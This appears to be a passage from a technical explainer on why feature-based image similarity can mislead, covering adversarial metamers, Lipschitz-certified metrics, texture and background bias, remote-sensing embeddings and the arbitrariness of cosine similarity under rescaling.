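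The usual defence is adversarial training, which generates such alterations during training and teaches the network to give the altered images their original labels. Feather and colleagues found that it also made metamers easier to recognise in every network they tried, while training with random changes of the same size did not. But no network's late-layer metamers became as recognisable as natural photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that withstood attacks better did not have clearly more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31, not statistically significant). Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that withstood attacks equally well, and the one that blurred its maps before discarding values had much more recognisable metamers. A feature distance that resists attacks can therefore still treat very different images as the same.

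Sara Ghazanfari and colleagues applied adversarial training to perceptual metrics in 2023 with R-LPIPS, a version of LPIPS that uses adversarially trained features. In the same year they proposed LipSim, which comes with a guarantee. It uses a network whose layers never increase the distance between two images, so that

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖

where φ turns an image into its feature vector. Suppose that candidate A is at a feature distance of 0.30 from the query and candidate B at 0.50. If an attacker changes the query by a pixel distance of δ, each of the two feature distances changes by at most δ. A therefore stays closer as long as δ is below 0.10. The guarantee covers every possible alteration of that size, including ones that nobody has thought of. But it holds only up to half the gap between the candidates, so near-ties get almost no protection.

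### Texture and background

Some features respond to a property that usually accompanies an object instead of the object itself. Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this in 2019 with pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape about 96% of the time, compared with only 22% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet. An image search that uses such features may return elephants when the query is a picture of that cat.

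The researchers then repainted ImageNet in the styles of many different paintings, so that texture no longer gave away the class. After training on these pictures, the network chose the shape 81% of the time. Much larger networks can choose the shape this often without training on repainted pictures. A 22-billion-weight vision transformer that Google researchers described in 2023 chose the shape 87% of the time.

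Training a network to rely less on texture doesn't fix its other faults. Feather and colleagues made metamers for two networks trained on the repainted pictures, and people found them as hard to recognise as metamers made for ordinary networks.

Backgrounds can dominate feature distances, as they do pixel distances, because they cover most of the frame. Suppose a search averages the feature vectors of all the square patches in an image, and that dog, cat, grass and snow each have a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others. If the query is a dog on grass that fills 10% of the frame, a cat of the same size on grass is at a distance of about 0.14, while a dog of the same size on snow is at about 1.27, so the search ranks the cat first.

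- A cat of the same size on grass is at a squared distance of 2 × 0.1² = 0.02.
- The same dog on snow is at 2 × 0.9² = 1.62, so the cat is far closer.
- If the user first crops all three pictures so that the animal fills 70% of the frame, the cat is at 2 × 0.7² = 0.98 and the dog on snow at 2 × 0.3² = 0.18.

Cropping to the subject therefore works well when the user knows what the subject is. It doesn't help if the user wants to match the background, as in a search for photographs of the same beach.

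A more elaborate network can also depend on backgrounds, since some objects usually appear in the same surroundings. In 2020, Kai Xiao and colleagues pasted objects from ImageNet photographs onto other backgrounds. With the most misleading backgrounds, networks misclassified up to 87.5% of the pictures, even though they classified the objects correctly when shown alone. More accurate networks tended to depend less on the background. The study tested labels rather than distances, but the networks computed those labels from the same features that an image search would use.

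### Pictures unlike the training data

A network trained on everyday photographs may lack features that capture the differences that matter in a specialised collection. In Scardace and colleagues' test on altered brain scans, a copy detector trained on ordinary photographs did much worse than a network trained on scans. One remedy is to use features from a network trained on similar images.

Training a model on the relevant kind of picture can be insufficient. RemoteCLIP was trained on satellite and aerial pictures, but in the three tests by Underwood and colleagues that used the output of real software, the cosine similarity of its final vectors matched people's judgments only 42.7% of the time on average, less often than a coin toss would.

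RSPD, the researchers' own measure, averaged 90.6% on the same tests with the same RemoteCLIP weights. One difference is that it uses seven layers instead of the last one. They had damaged 100 aerial pictures in 11 ways, at five levels of severity, and checked which layer's distance rose most steadily with the damage. The first layer was best for blur and faded colour, the ninth for added objects and the tenth for misalignment. Moving the scene moderately or inserting objects into it hardly changed the final vector.

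Second, RSPD compares the pictures square by square. In each layer of a vision transformer, every square gathers information from the squares most relevant to it. RSPD makes the squares of one picture gather information from the other picture instead, and measures how much the result differs from the usual one. The scale of these differences varies by layer, so RSPD converts each to its rank among distances measured on the damaged pictures. A difference larger than 80% of those distances counts as 0.8, and the final score is the average over the seven layers.

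Because both things changed at once, we can't tell from the results how much each contributed. The damaged pictures used to choose the layers may also overlap with RemoteCLIP's training data. Still, two measures with the same weights differed by 48 points, which is strong evidence that the choice of network can matter less than how a search uses it.

### Cosine similarity when the scale is arbitrary

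Cosine similarity can mislead even when the model behind the features is accurate. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show this for a simple model that recommends films or other items. X is a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, and the model learns two matrices A and B by minimising

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

The first term measures the errors in the predictions, and the second, weighted by λ, keeps the numbers in ABᵀ small. Each row of B is an item's embedding, and each row of XA is a user's embedding. The prediction for a user and an item is the inner product of their embeddings.

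Now take any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal, and replace A with AD and B with BD⁻¹. Since

(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = A D D⁻¹ Bᵀ = ABᵀ

nothing in the formula changes. The new model makes the same predictions and is exactly as good by the training objective, but the item embeddings are different and so are the angles between them.

Suppose a user's embedding is (2, 1) and two items have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions are 3 and 1, and the cosine similarity of the items is 0.

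- With D = diag(1, 10), the user becomes (2, 10) and the items (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the items now have a cosine similarity of 0.98.
- With D = diag(10, 1), the items become (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), and their cosine similarity is −0.98.

The same model can thus make two items almost identical, unrelated or almost opposite. If the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of D gives every pair of different items a similarity of exactly 0.

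The problem depends on the training objective. If the penalty is λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²), which limits the two sets of embeddings separately, the rescaling changes the penalty, so the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect angles. Steck and colleagues note that a unique similarity isn't necessarily a good one. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, the pattern of similarities among the items varied greatly with the choice of scale. All their proofs and experiments concern linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems.

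*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the result but attributes it to the training objective, not to cosine similarity. If training uses a suitable objective and requires every embedding to have length 1, individual dimensions can't be rescaled freely. This applies to CLIP because its training compares vectors by cosine similarity.

Distances between features from the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier can mislead because the classifier's answers don't determine the scale of each feature. Many networks replace negative responses with zero, and multiplying a response by a positive number before this step has the same effect as multiplying it afterwards. So we can multiply all the weights leading into one hidden unit by 10 and divide the weights leading out of it by 10, and the classifier will give the same answers for every picture. But that unit now counts 100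 times as much in the squared L2 distance between two feature vectors, and the cosine similarity changes as well. In practice, training usually penalises large weights, which limits how uneven the scales become but doesn't ensure that they suit a search for similar images.

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation over the collection is a simple way to remove arbitrary differences in scale. Multiplying a feature by 10 also multiplies its standard deviation by 10, so the factor cancels. But a feature that barely varies, perhaps because it contains only noise, then counts as much as the most informative one.
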